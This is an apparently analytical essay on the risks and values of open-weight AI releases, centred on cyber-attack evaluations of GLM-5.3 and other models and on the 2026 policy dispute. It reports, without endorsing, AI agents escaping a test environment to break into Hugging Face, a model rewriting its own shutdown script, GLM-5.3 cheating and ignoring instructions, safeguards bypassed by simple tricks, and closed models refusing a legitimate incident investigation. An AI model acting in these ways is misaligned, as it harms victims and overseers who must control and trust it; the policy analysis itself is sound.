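AISI's results also give a rough idea of what GLM-5.2 added to the open models already available. On the 70 tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 gave anyone who could run it about three more months of closed-model progress. But AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices, so an attacker with an easy target might reasonably choose the weaker model.

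UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the next major open model, in July, before Moonshot published the weights. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But when the testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, it never turned one into full control of the target. The best closed models did so for 20 on average.

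### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. The model had become better at hacking than the company expected, and Zhipu wanted time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Zhipu posted the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen’s *GLM-5.3* (2026).

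In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software. This was less than a point above the best American models. The bigger change was in exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 Chrome flaws to measure how far a model gets towards taking over the target.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
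|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Zhipu |

Scores from different testers are not strictly comparable, but Zhipu scored GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, close to CAISI's figure. Japan's AI Safety Institute later confirmed the size of the improvement, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

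*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-funded group could in principle have done something similar. OpenAI's hacking training had barely improved gpt-oss a year earlier, but it used only 264 puzzles, whereas Zhipu used a much larger and more varied set of tasks. Few criminals could match Zhipu's resources, but its success suggests that a developer's worst-case test can badly underestimate what a stronger team would get out of the same weights.

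OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the alarm might be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 had not gained full control with any of the 41 Chrome flaws. But GLM-5.3 turned out to be considerably better at this.

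Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*. The researchers also used it to find previously unknown browser flaws, and tested the resulting attack in isolation. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

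Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it benefits when people think GLM-5.3 is unsafe. But its findings about the model's ability fit the other evidence. CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking, in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite. Anthropic's figures for bypassing the safeguards are probably less important than they sound, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reported that versions without safeguards were already circulating, but AI agents write that site's articles and no person checks them before publication.

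Zhipu had explained its position before Anthropic's report. It had built three protections: a filter on requests to its service, checks on what the model was being used for, and training to refuse dangerous requests. Zhipu said in August that only the training would still work after release, according to 证券时报, a Chinese financial newspaper. Zhipu also presented the model as a tool for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

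GLM-5.3 seems to have added risk by most of the usual baselines. Fasano and colleagues compared it mainly with closed models whose safeguards work, and judged that it significantly increased what malicious people could do. The ExploitBench scores suggest that it was also much more capable than Kimi K3, the best open model at the time. Zhipu also could not be sure that a rival would otherwise have soon released an equally dangerous model. Moonshot, for example, chose to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

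The security company Irregular ran longer simulated attacks in October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it had cheated. This behavior could make the model less reliable for criminals, but it could also cause accidents for honest users.

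All these results come from controlled tests, so they show what GLM-5.3 can do but don't measure how often people misuse it. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack is not clear evidence about open weights, because it happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Misuse of GLM-5.3 would also be hard to document, because Zhipu cannot see what people do with their own copies.

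### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

Supporters of open weights can cite this incident in their favor, because a closed model did the damage and the victim got help from an open Chinese model when other closed models refused.

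Critics can point out that the trouble started with an AI system that was very good at hacking and that its developer could not contain. If a model like that had been open, anyone could have run it, and OpenAI could not have switched it off as it later did. They can also say that developers of closed models could solve the problem of refusals without publishing anything, by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

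Both readings are fair, but each depends on a different comparison. GLM-5.2 clearly helped Hugging Face more than a closed model that refused. Whether it helped more than a closed model with special access for defenders depends on how quickly Hugging Face could have got that access during the emergency. An older open model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro might also have been good enough. The incident is therefore good evidence for having some capable open models available, but weaker evidence that the release of GLM-5.2 in particular was needed.

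The story also provides little evidence about whether GLM-5.3 should be public. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a model that was about four months behind the leading closed ones and much worse at building attacks than its successor, so investigating a break-in may not require a model that can carry one out.

### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

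Mythos Preview is the best example so far. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders in April through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights became public four to five months later. In July, Mowshowitz had predicted that open models would probably match Mythos within a year, and AISI had warned that the gap it had measured could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Within weeks of Mowshowitz's prediction, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

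After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix and get people to install it. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that when AI models were used to look for new flaws in the CyberGym research, they caused 759 crashes, of which only nine were confirmed as previously unknown vulnerabilities. A person would have to sort through about 84 crashes to find each one.

A shorter gap between closed and open models can be much worse for defenders who are already working as fast as they can. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that defenders learn of 1,000 serious flaws when a new closed model appears, and programmers can fix 150 a month. If a new open model appears seven months later, all the flaws will have been fixed. If it appears after four months, programmers will have fixed 600, leaving 400 that attackers could find with the open model. If users take another month to install each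 fix, they will be protected from only 450 of the flaws at four months.

By the same reasoning, Zhipu's two-week delay was helpful but modest. It made up about a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Only people with access to the best closed models get the preparation time, which also limits its value. A large software company may have been part of Project Glasswing, but a small hospital probably was not. Organisations without that access may first be able to use such a tool when a strong open model is released, on the same day as attackers. Even then, not everyone can run the model. Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has.

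The Lawfare article argues that the shrinking gap is a reason to stop relying on restrictions. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on improving security. Better security is worthwhile whatever happens with open weights, but it takes time. A policy that delayed the next open model by six months could give that work more time, even if anyone could eventually get the model.

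### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Zhipu offers the most specific figures on defensive use. In August it said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Zhipu says that 100 security organisations had connected GLM models to their products or operations by mid-September.

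These are real benefits, although the figures come from the company selling the models. Counting flaws doesn't show how many were fixed, or whether a closed model would have found them anyway. Mythos Preview had helped Glasswing's defenders find far more flaws without anyone publishing its weights.

The argument that open-weight models help attackers rests more on forecasts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that security researchers were worried about GLM-5.2 because it matched the abilities of leading American models at about half the cost. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that cybercrime has no single bottleneck, so criminals would benefit from a model they can run privately that helps with many parts of an attack. One person could manage a team of AI agents that break into a network, stay hidden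 and spread to other machines.

That account of how GLM-5.2 could be used is plausible, and the tests confirm that open models now have many of the necessary skills. But a forecast of more crime is hard to compare with a list of repaired software. A fair comparison would track the same flaws after a model's release and record whether defenders installed a fix before attackers exploited each one. Without such data, there is no strong evidence for either the July letter's claim that openness favours defenders or Amodei's doubts about it.

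GLM-5.3 may also make some defenders safer and others less safe. A company that scans its software every day and installs fixes within hours could end up safer. A town council with old computers and no security staff would gain almost nothing from the model, while its attackers would have a better tool.

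## Value disputes about access

Even if better tests showed exactly how much GLM-5.3 helps attackers and defenders, people would still disagree about whether Zhipu should have released its weights. They want access to AI for different reasons, and some are more willing than others to accept a small chance of disaster.

### What people want from access

Supporters of open weights appeal to at least six values. A closed service could satisfy some of them quite well.

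| Value | What supporters want | Could a closed service provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed power | A few companies do not control AI | Partly, with enough competition or regulation |
| Control over behaviour | Users decide what a model may say and do | Only as far as the provider allows |
| Privacy | Nobody else sees the user's data | Yes, if the user trusts whoever runs the servers |
| Scientific study | Researchers can inspect a model and repeat experiments | Partly, through supervised access |
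| National independence | No foreign company or government can cut off access | Only in countries whose own companies train strong models |
| Affordability | People with little money can use good models | Yes, with low prices or subsidies |

If OpenAI halved its prices, someone who cares mainly about affordability might lose interest in open weights, but the price cut would not address a government's fear of losing access. Both could support open weights and still disagree about which compromises to accept.

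The dispute over how a model may behave is mostly moral. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model imposes its own view of acceptable behaviour on everyone who uses it. People who have the weights can set different limits. Researchers simulating human behaviour, for example, used models without safety filters because real people are sometimes abusive, and most closed models would have suppressed abusive output. A fraudster can remove a model's refusals in the same way. Someone who thinks adults should choose their own tools will see removing a refusal as harmless until a person gets hurt, while a critic may think nobody was entitled to remove it.

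Privacy depends on who controls the hardware as well as on access to the weights. According to Semafor, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argued that the key factor is who owns and operates the server, regardless of which country the model comes from. A bank that runs an open model on rented machines, for example, has to trust the cloud company much as it would trust the provider of a closed model, though the published weights let it choose between cloud companies.

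### What "democratising AI" means

Companies often describe several of these values at once as "democratising AI". In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper in favour of withholding some models, separates four things the phrase can refer to: the use of AI, its development, its benefits and its governance.

Democratising use means making AI cheap and easy enough for most people to use, which a closed chatbot can do. Democratising development means letting more people build and change AI systems, and publishing weights helps a great deal with this. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Democratising benefits mostly means sharing the profits, through taxes, philanthropy or the market. Publishing a model may lower prices,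 but it does not oblige anyone to share what they earn.

Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how AI is developed, used and shared. This can conflict with the other meanings of democratisation, because voters may want less access. Seger points out that democracies set speed limits and restrict guns and medicines. Keeping some models closed would be the democratic choice if a majority wanted it.

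Seger also finds Stability AI's decision ironic. Mostaque said the company trusted the community and did not want a "centralised, unelected entity" to control powerful technology. But one company decided to publish a model that people could easily modify to make fake images of real people, and the women who later appeared in those images had no say in the decision.

This criticism applies equally to closed developers, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide who may use Mythos. Seger's argument supports public decisions about release, but it does not show that the public would decide to withhold anything. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that democratising AI requires democratic governance, and it offers a scale for judging how far an organisation has gone towards it. The paper treats Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional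 AI, two projects that asked members of the public how AI should behave, as promising first steps.

Researchers also use the word "democratisation" loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that used the term. Of these, 59% did not explain how democratisation would come about and 75% did not state its purpose. Those that stated a purpose mostly meant wider access and use.

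### Rules for deciding

People who agree about a release's benefits and risks could still reach opposite decisions if they apply different decision rules. For example, they might all agree that a release would bring benefits worth 10 units and carry a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would do 5,000 units of harm (these numbers are invented).

One rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 5,000 units gives an expected loss of 5 units. The benefit of publishing is 10 units, so publishing is better than withholding by 5 units. Withholding would be better only if the chance of catastrophe rose above 0.2%.

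Another rule caps catastrophic risk. If the cap is 0.01%, the release carries ten times the allowed risk, and the developer must withhold the model however large its benefits.

Under a third rule, a presumption for liberty, developers may publish unless somebody shows that the release would do more harm than good. Nobody can show that here, because the expected harm is half the benefit.

The strongest argument for a cap is that developers publish many models. If they made 100 independent releases like this one, expected value would favour each release, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. If every release were at the cap, that chance would be about 1%. A good average matters little if society cannot recover from the first catastrophe. The cap also works when nobody can estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. If the true loss were 50,000 units instead of 5,000,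 the expected loss would be 50, and relying on the lower figure would have been a serious mistake.

A cap ignores what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Even if the benefit were 1,000 units because the model helped doctors save lives, a cap of 0.01% would forbid its release. Someone also has to choose the cap, and a cap of 0.1% would have allowed the original release.

The burden of proof matters more when the probability is uncertain. Suppose everyone agrees that three estimates of the chance of catastrophe are equally credible: 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.6%. Their average is 0.24%, which makes the expected loss 12 units, so expected value now favours withholding the model. But two of the three estimates are below the break-even point of 0.2%, so a critic cannot show that the release would probably do more harm than good, and the developer cannot rule it out.

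| Rule | Chance of catastrophe known to be 0.1% | Three equally credible estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Publish | Withhold |
| Cap of 0.01% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Critics must show that net harm is likely | Publish | Publish |
| Developer must rule out net harm | Publish | Withhold |

The AI Frontiers commentator puts the burden of proof roughly on critics, while Özcan and colleagues put it on the developer.

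In many countries, the burden of proof falls on a company to show that a new medicine is safe, but on the government to justify banning a book. Supporters of open release tend to compare weights to books, while critics tend to compare them to medicines. Neither comparison fits very well, because weights are information that people can copy and study, but they can also do things for their users that a book cannot.

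### Limiting the spread or building resilience

So far the risk in the example has been fixed, but society can also lower it by strengthening its defences. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach, called resilience, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think limiting who has a dangerous capability is hard because the knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that limits leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and that if a limit fails there may be no other defence. They would rather put defences close to the harm, such as the email filters that stop phishing.

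An article in Just Security makes a similar argument about competition with China. It argues that export controls may gain some time, but that trying to restrict the spread of models is unlikely to succeed when people on every continent are adapting them.

CFG, the think tank that published the report by Özcan and colleagues, defends limits. It wants evaluators to ask whether an open model with a given level of capability can be released safely "under current conditions", or what further safeguards it would need. On this view, once better defences are in place, they are a good reason to publish more models. This reply is stronger for biological weapons, where defences are slow to build, than for phishing. But CFG does not treat limits as a substitute for resilience, and it also wants agencies that deal with chemical weapons and cyber defence to exchange intelligence with AI safety institutes.

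In the original example, suppose that better defences would cost 3 units and cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02%. The expected loss would fall to 1 unit, so publishing with the defences would be worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 units, compared with 5 without them. Someone who uses expected value should therefore pay for the defences and publish, but someone who accepts the cap of 0.01% should still not publish, because the remaining risk is twice the limit.

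The two approaches also burden different people. If a government limits release, the burden falls on the developer and the people who would have used the model. If it relies on resilience, much of the burden falls on hospitals, town councils and volunteers who maintain free software, none of whom chose to publish the model. A government could pay for their defences, but supporters of resilience need to explain what should happen if it does not.

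### Who gains and who bears the risk

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose people in the developer's country receive 8 of the 10 units of benefit but bear only 1 of the 5 units of expected loss, so they are 7 units better off. Everyone else gets 2 units of benefit and 4 of expected loss, so they are 2 worse off. The total is still positive, but a majority of the world might reasonably vote against the release.

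Real gains are probably spread more widely than that. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that people across Africa and Latin America have quickly taken up Chinese open models, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Few of these countries could have trained anything comparable. Of the significant AI models developed last year, 59 came from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain, according to a count cited by Hedlin. Everyone else must usually choose between renting a foreign model and downloading one. Renters can lose access, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June.

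The risks cross borders too. A pandemic started with a model's help would spread beyond the country that published the model, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are poor. A country with few security specialists is less able to repair its software before criminals get better hacking tools. Its citizens have no vote in the United States or China, whether the decision there is to publish a model or withhold it.

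China has offered developing countries its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. In July, 29 countries became founding members. Becoming less dependent on American companies may give China more influence, however. Cheung and Wang quote the Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries receiving open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. This influence seems weaker than the power to switch off a service, because a country that has the weights can keep using them if it falls out with China.

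### Openness and control in China

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". He immediately went on to call for "security and controllability", and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks these later remarks show that some people misread the speech when they took it as support for publishing weights whatever the risk. In Webster's view, the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

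The Chinese government's reasons for allowing open-weight releases have little to do with individual freedom. According to Cheung and Wang, officials value open weights because ministries, banks and the army can run them offline on secret data, without relying on a supplier that could cut them off. Releases also let developers abroad improve Chinese models and help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Webster doubts that the government is worried about dissidents using the models. People in China have to prove their identity to get online, and developers train some political limits into the weights. A government can therefore support open weights for national independence while refusing to let its citizens decide what a model may say.

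Webster suggests that officials may also expect American companies, which are further ahead, to run into any new danger first, so that China could stop its own releases in time. But China would have less warning as the gap narrows. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It notes that the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July about limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

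On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which a spokesperson explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code by themselves and require a licence to export AI that helps find software flaws. Open-source releases would get the licence automatically, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Until the final rules take effect, companies have to register before exporting anything on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

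Oddly, the draft could require an ordinary licence for a company to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, but would grant an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide. The rules would give officials a record of what companies export, but an automatic licence involves little judgement about whether a release is safe. The spokesperson did not explain how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3.

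Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to register basic models, but they would have to submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. Huang Li would forbid developers to publish any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read strictly, the ban on weights that could help find flaws would rule out most good programming models.

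DeepSeek adopted its own version of this approach on 3 December. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve a model's online service and open release separately, and compare each candidate for release with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. A week earlier, testers at Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. People who download a model do not get those safeguards, so it makes sense to approve the two kinds of access separately.

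### Weights without computing power

Anyone can copy open weights but few can afford the hardware, which is a difficulty for people who want open weights to disperse power. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

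A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people cannot run the largest models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which can, already has better ones. If this is right, it also weakens the argument that publishing the largest models disperses power.

Suppose a small country can afford to run 100 copies of an open model, and a large American company can run a million. Both use the same weights, so each copy is equally capable. The country can use its copies to analyse secret documents or check a supplier's claims. It cannot match the company in drug research or software, where the number of copies working at once may matter a great deal.

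The hardware shortage may limit the benefits of open weights more than some of the risks. A health service that answers millions of questions a day needs a lot of computing power, but a criminal may need only one successful attack. AISI's long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. The Zhipu engineer's reassurance therefore applies better to harms that need many copies of a model than to harms that need a few.

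Publishing weights also does not give anyone the means to train the next model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers learn from their users' conversations, while open developers usually cannot see how people use their models. Some open developers are looking for other ways to profit from that use. Webster reports that Alibaba, like Moonshot, now wants a share of the revenue when other companies sell access to its best open models.

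Even so, Chinese developers are no more than a few months behind despite a shortage of computing power. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, and users of a large model can move to another cloud company if theirs raises its prices. Published weights make it much easier to leave a supplier but help much less in competing with the largest companies. Someone who wants openness mainly to disperse power therefore has good reason to support public funding for computing power too, which the July letter also requested.

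## How differing definitions make the sides miss each other

On 27 July 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Two days later Masnick (2026) published *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, and used the rest of the headline to accuse the company of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". People disagreed partly because they meant different things by "ban", and several other words in the dispute are just as ambiguous.

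### What counts as open

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the model's parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data they can legally share. They must describe the rest of the data in detail. In trial checks, volunteers passed Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5 but failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral.

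Some critics find this too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier calls the definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he regards as a neural network's real source code. The initiative replies that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records. With a good enough description of the data, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

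Companies and commentators often use "open source" far more loosely. Jasser (2026), in *'Open-Washing' Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, objected on 25 July to people calling Kimi K3 open source before Moonshot had published even its weights. "Open-washing" means claiming the credit for openness without providing the transparency that earns it. When Jasser asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it refused to answer. Once the weights are public, a researcher can find out whether such a refusal comes from the app or the model, but only the training data would show whether Moonshot had left the protests out of it.

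The definition does not measure safety, and the initiative calls responsible development a separate conversation. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, so a licence that forbids weapons research does not meet the definition. OLMo is more open than Kimi K3 by this standard, but Kimi K3 would be far more useful to a hacker. Someone who says "open models are safer" could be thinking of either model.

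### What counts as a ban

In July 2026, people used "ban" for several measures. One was a rule against American companies using Chinese open models. The Trump administration also considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The open letter's signatories argued against prohibiting "open weights", which would cover a rule against publishing the weights of any model, including American ones.

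Amodei's critics use the word even more broadly. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls mandatory safety testing "functionally a ban", expecting it to confine progress to big companies. But Iaso's example is a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that summarises chat messages on a local machine. Amodei praised proposals that would exempt less capable models, so this one would probably not need testing.

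The criticism is stronger for a model like the next Kimi. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to certify safeguards that they cannot maintain once other people hold the weights. Such a law can prevent the release of some open models without mentioning open models at all.

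In his July statement, Amodei does not explain what should happen to a model that fails its tests. In June, he called for the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A compulsory test combined with a power to block would amount to a ban on some releases. Amodei's denial is still accurate, because it concerns a ban on open-weight models "as a category". The two sides would understand each other better if they dropped the word "ban" and discussed which models a rule would stop.

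### Safe, risky and dangerous

The signatories write that closed models are "not inherently safe" because they can be stolen or misused, or can fail unnoticed. By that standard, no powerful model is safe. A developer may call a model safe because it refuses dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues' framework is stricter, requiring for full release that the risk also be acceptable after someone has removed the refusals. A model that is safe to chat with by the developer's standard can therefore be unsafe to publish by theirs.

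"Risk" can mean absolute or marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues use it both ways. They leave loss of control off their list of risks, but they also adopt a set of red lines that includes it, so a model that crossed one could still have its release suspended. The omission is therefore a judgement about marginal risk only, though a quick reader might take it to mean that the danger is negligible. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear how much counterfactual, or marginal, risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

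"Uplift" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and the 2025 laboratory trial both measured uplift over web search. Anthropic's trial scored written plans and found a clear benefit, while the laboratory trial scored laboratory work and did not. Microsoft's safety policy also compares new models with the open models already available. A report that a model gives "little uplift" could therefore mean that it helps little more than a search engine, or little more than an open model such as Kimi K3.

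Under Tse and colleagues' lower bar for open models, whether a model has a "dangerous capability" depends partly on how it will be released, although the term suggests a fact about the model alone. Suppose testers score how much a model helps with biological weapons from 0 to 100, and set the limit at 70 for closed models and 50 for open ones (the scale and numbers are invented). A model that scored 60 would have a dangerous capability only if its developer meant to publish the weights.

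Amodei wants open and closed models to go through the same testing, but this does not settle whether they should have the same pass mark. If they should, Amodei's policy would be more lenient towards open models than the framework that Zhipu, which publishes open models, helped to write. Amodei's list of dangers in June also included the ability to automate research and development, which the July statement does not mention.

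### The July exchange, claim by claim

The table lists the main claims in the letter, taken from the copy Microsoft posted, and in Amodei's reply on Anthropic's website. Neither document names a particular model as too dangerous to publish or as safe enough.

| Claim | Harm | Baseline | Models meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories: governments should not prohibit open weights | Mainly cyberattack | Attackers use advanced AI anyway | Open-weight models in general |
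| Amodei: stopping American companies from using open models would not reduce misuse | Cyber and biological attacks | Criminals keep using the models | Open models from any country, especially today's Chinese ones |
| Signatories: relying only on closed models is not inherently safe | Theft, misuse, hidden failures and dependence on a few providers | A mixture of open and closed models | Advanced models in general |
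| Amodei: open models may carry more risk than closed ones | Cyber and biological attacks, alignment problems | Closed models with guardrails and monitoring | Powerful models |
| Signatories: open models strengthen defenders | Cyberattack | Defenders whose models are weaker than the attackers' | Models comparable to those attackers use |
| Amodei: broad access may well help attackers more | A pandemic, as the example | Narrower access to the same abilities | "Sufficiently capable" models, perhaps future ones |
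| Signatories: outside scrutiny improves safeguards | Vulnerabilities and other faults | Closed models that outsiders cannot examine | Open-weight models in general |
| Amodei: testing before release should be mandatory | Cyber, biological and alignment risks | Release without compulsory tests | "Sufficiently capable" models, open or closed |

Several of these claims are compatible, although they sound opposed. The signatories and Amodei both reject a general prohibition on open weights. Amodei can also accept that closed models sometimes fail while thinking that open ones are riskier. For example, if a closed model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster and an open one had a 2% chance, the open model would be twice as dangerous even though the closed one was not "inherently safe".

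The two sides disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but their documents address different claims. The signatories write that open models "broaden defensive capability", without comparing this with what attackers gain. Amodei rejects the stronger claim that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories still need something close to that claim, because better defenses are little comfort if attackers gain twice as much.

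The two sides also have different harms in mind. Forlini described the disagreement as one about cybersecurity, but Amodei's example was a virus. Open models might help defenders more in cybersecurity and attackers more in biology, in which case both examples would be sound. To find out whether the two sides contradict each other, someone would have to ask them both about the same harm and the same model, such as whether publishing GLM-5.3 caused more break-ins than it prevented.

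The signatories also expect outside researchers to improve safeguards, while Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Both could be right about different safeguards. Researchers can study a model's refusals more closely when they have its weights, but studying them does not help researchers build a refusal that users cannot remove.

In other places, the two sides use similar wording but disagree. The signatories object to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default", and Amodei wants tests to settle the question instead of people deciding it in advance. But the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a test before release can only demonstrate an ability. If a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, Amodei would want to know before anybody had tried it, while a government that took the signatories'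 phrase literally would have to wait until somebody had tried it before acting.

Both sides also want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for distillation. The signatories contrast ordinary distillation with unlawful copying, while Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations. Neither document gives a way to tell which kind a developer has carried out. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called distillation theft, and Masnick calls it a form of learning. The two sides' agreement about frameworks may not last once somebody has to decide whether Moonshot broke the rules.

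### Attempts to agree on terms

The Open Source Initiative developed its definition through a year-long public process, but this did not end the debate. In January 2025 another group offered a separate Open Weight Definition. *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) quotes a complaint that defining levels of openness for each component would be more workable than having a small group write a definition "that isn't fit for purpose".

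Nobel and colleagues take this approach further. They criticise the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan for treating "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing, and they describe separately how open a system's data, code, weights, computing power and operating records are. This is more precise, although a legislator might reasonably want a shorter definition.

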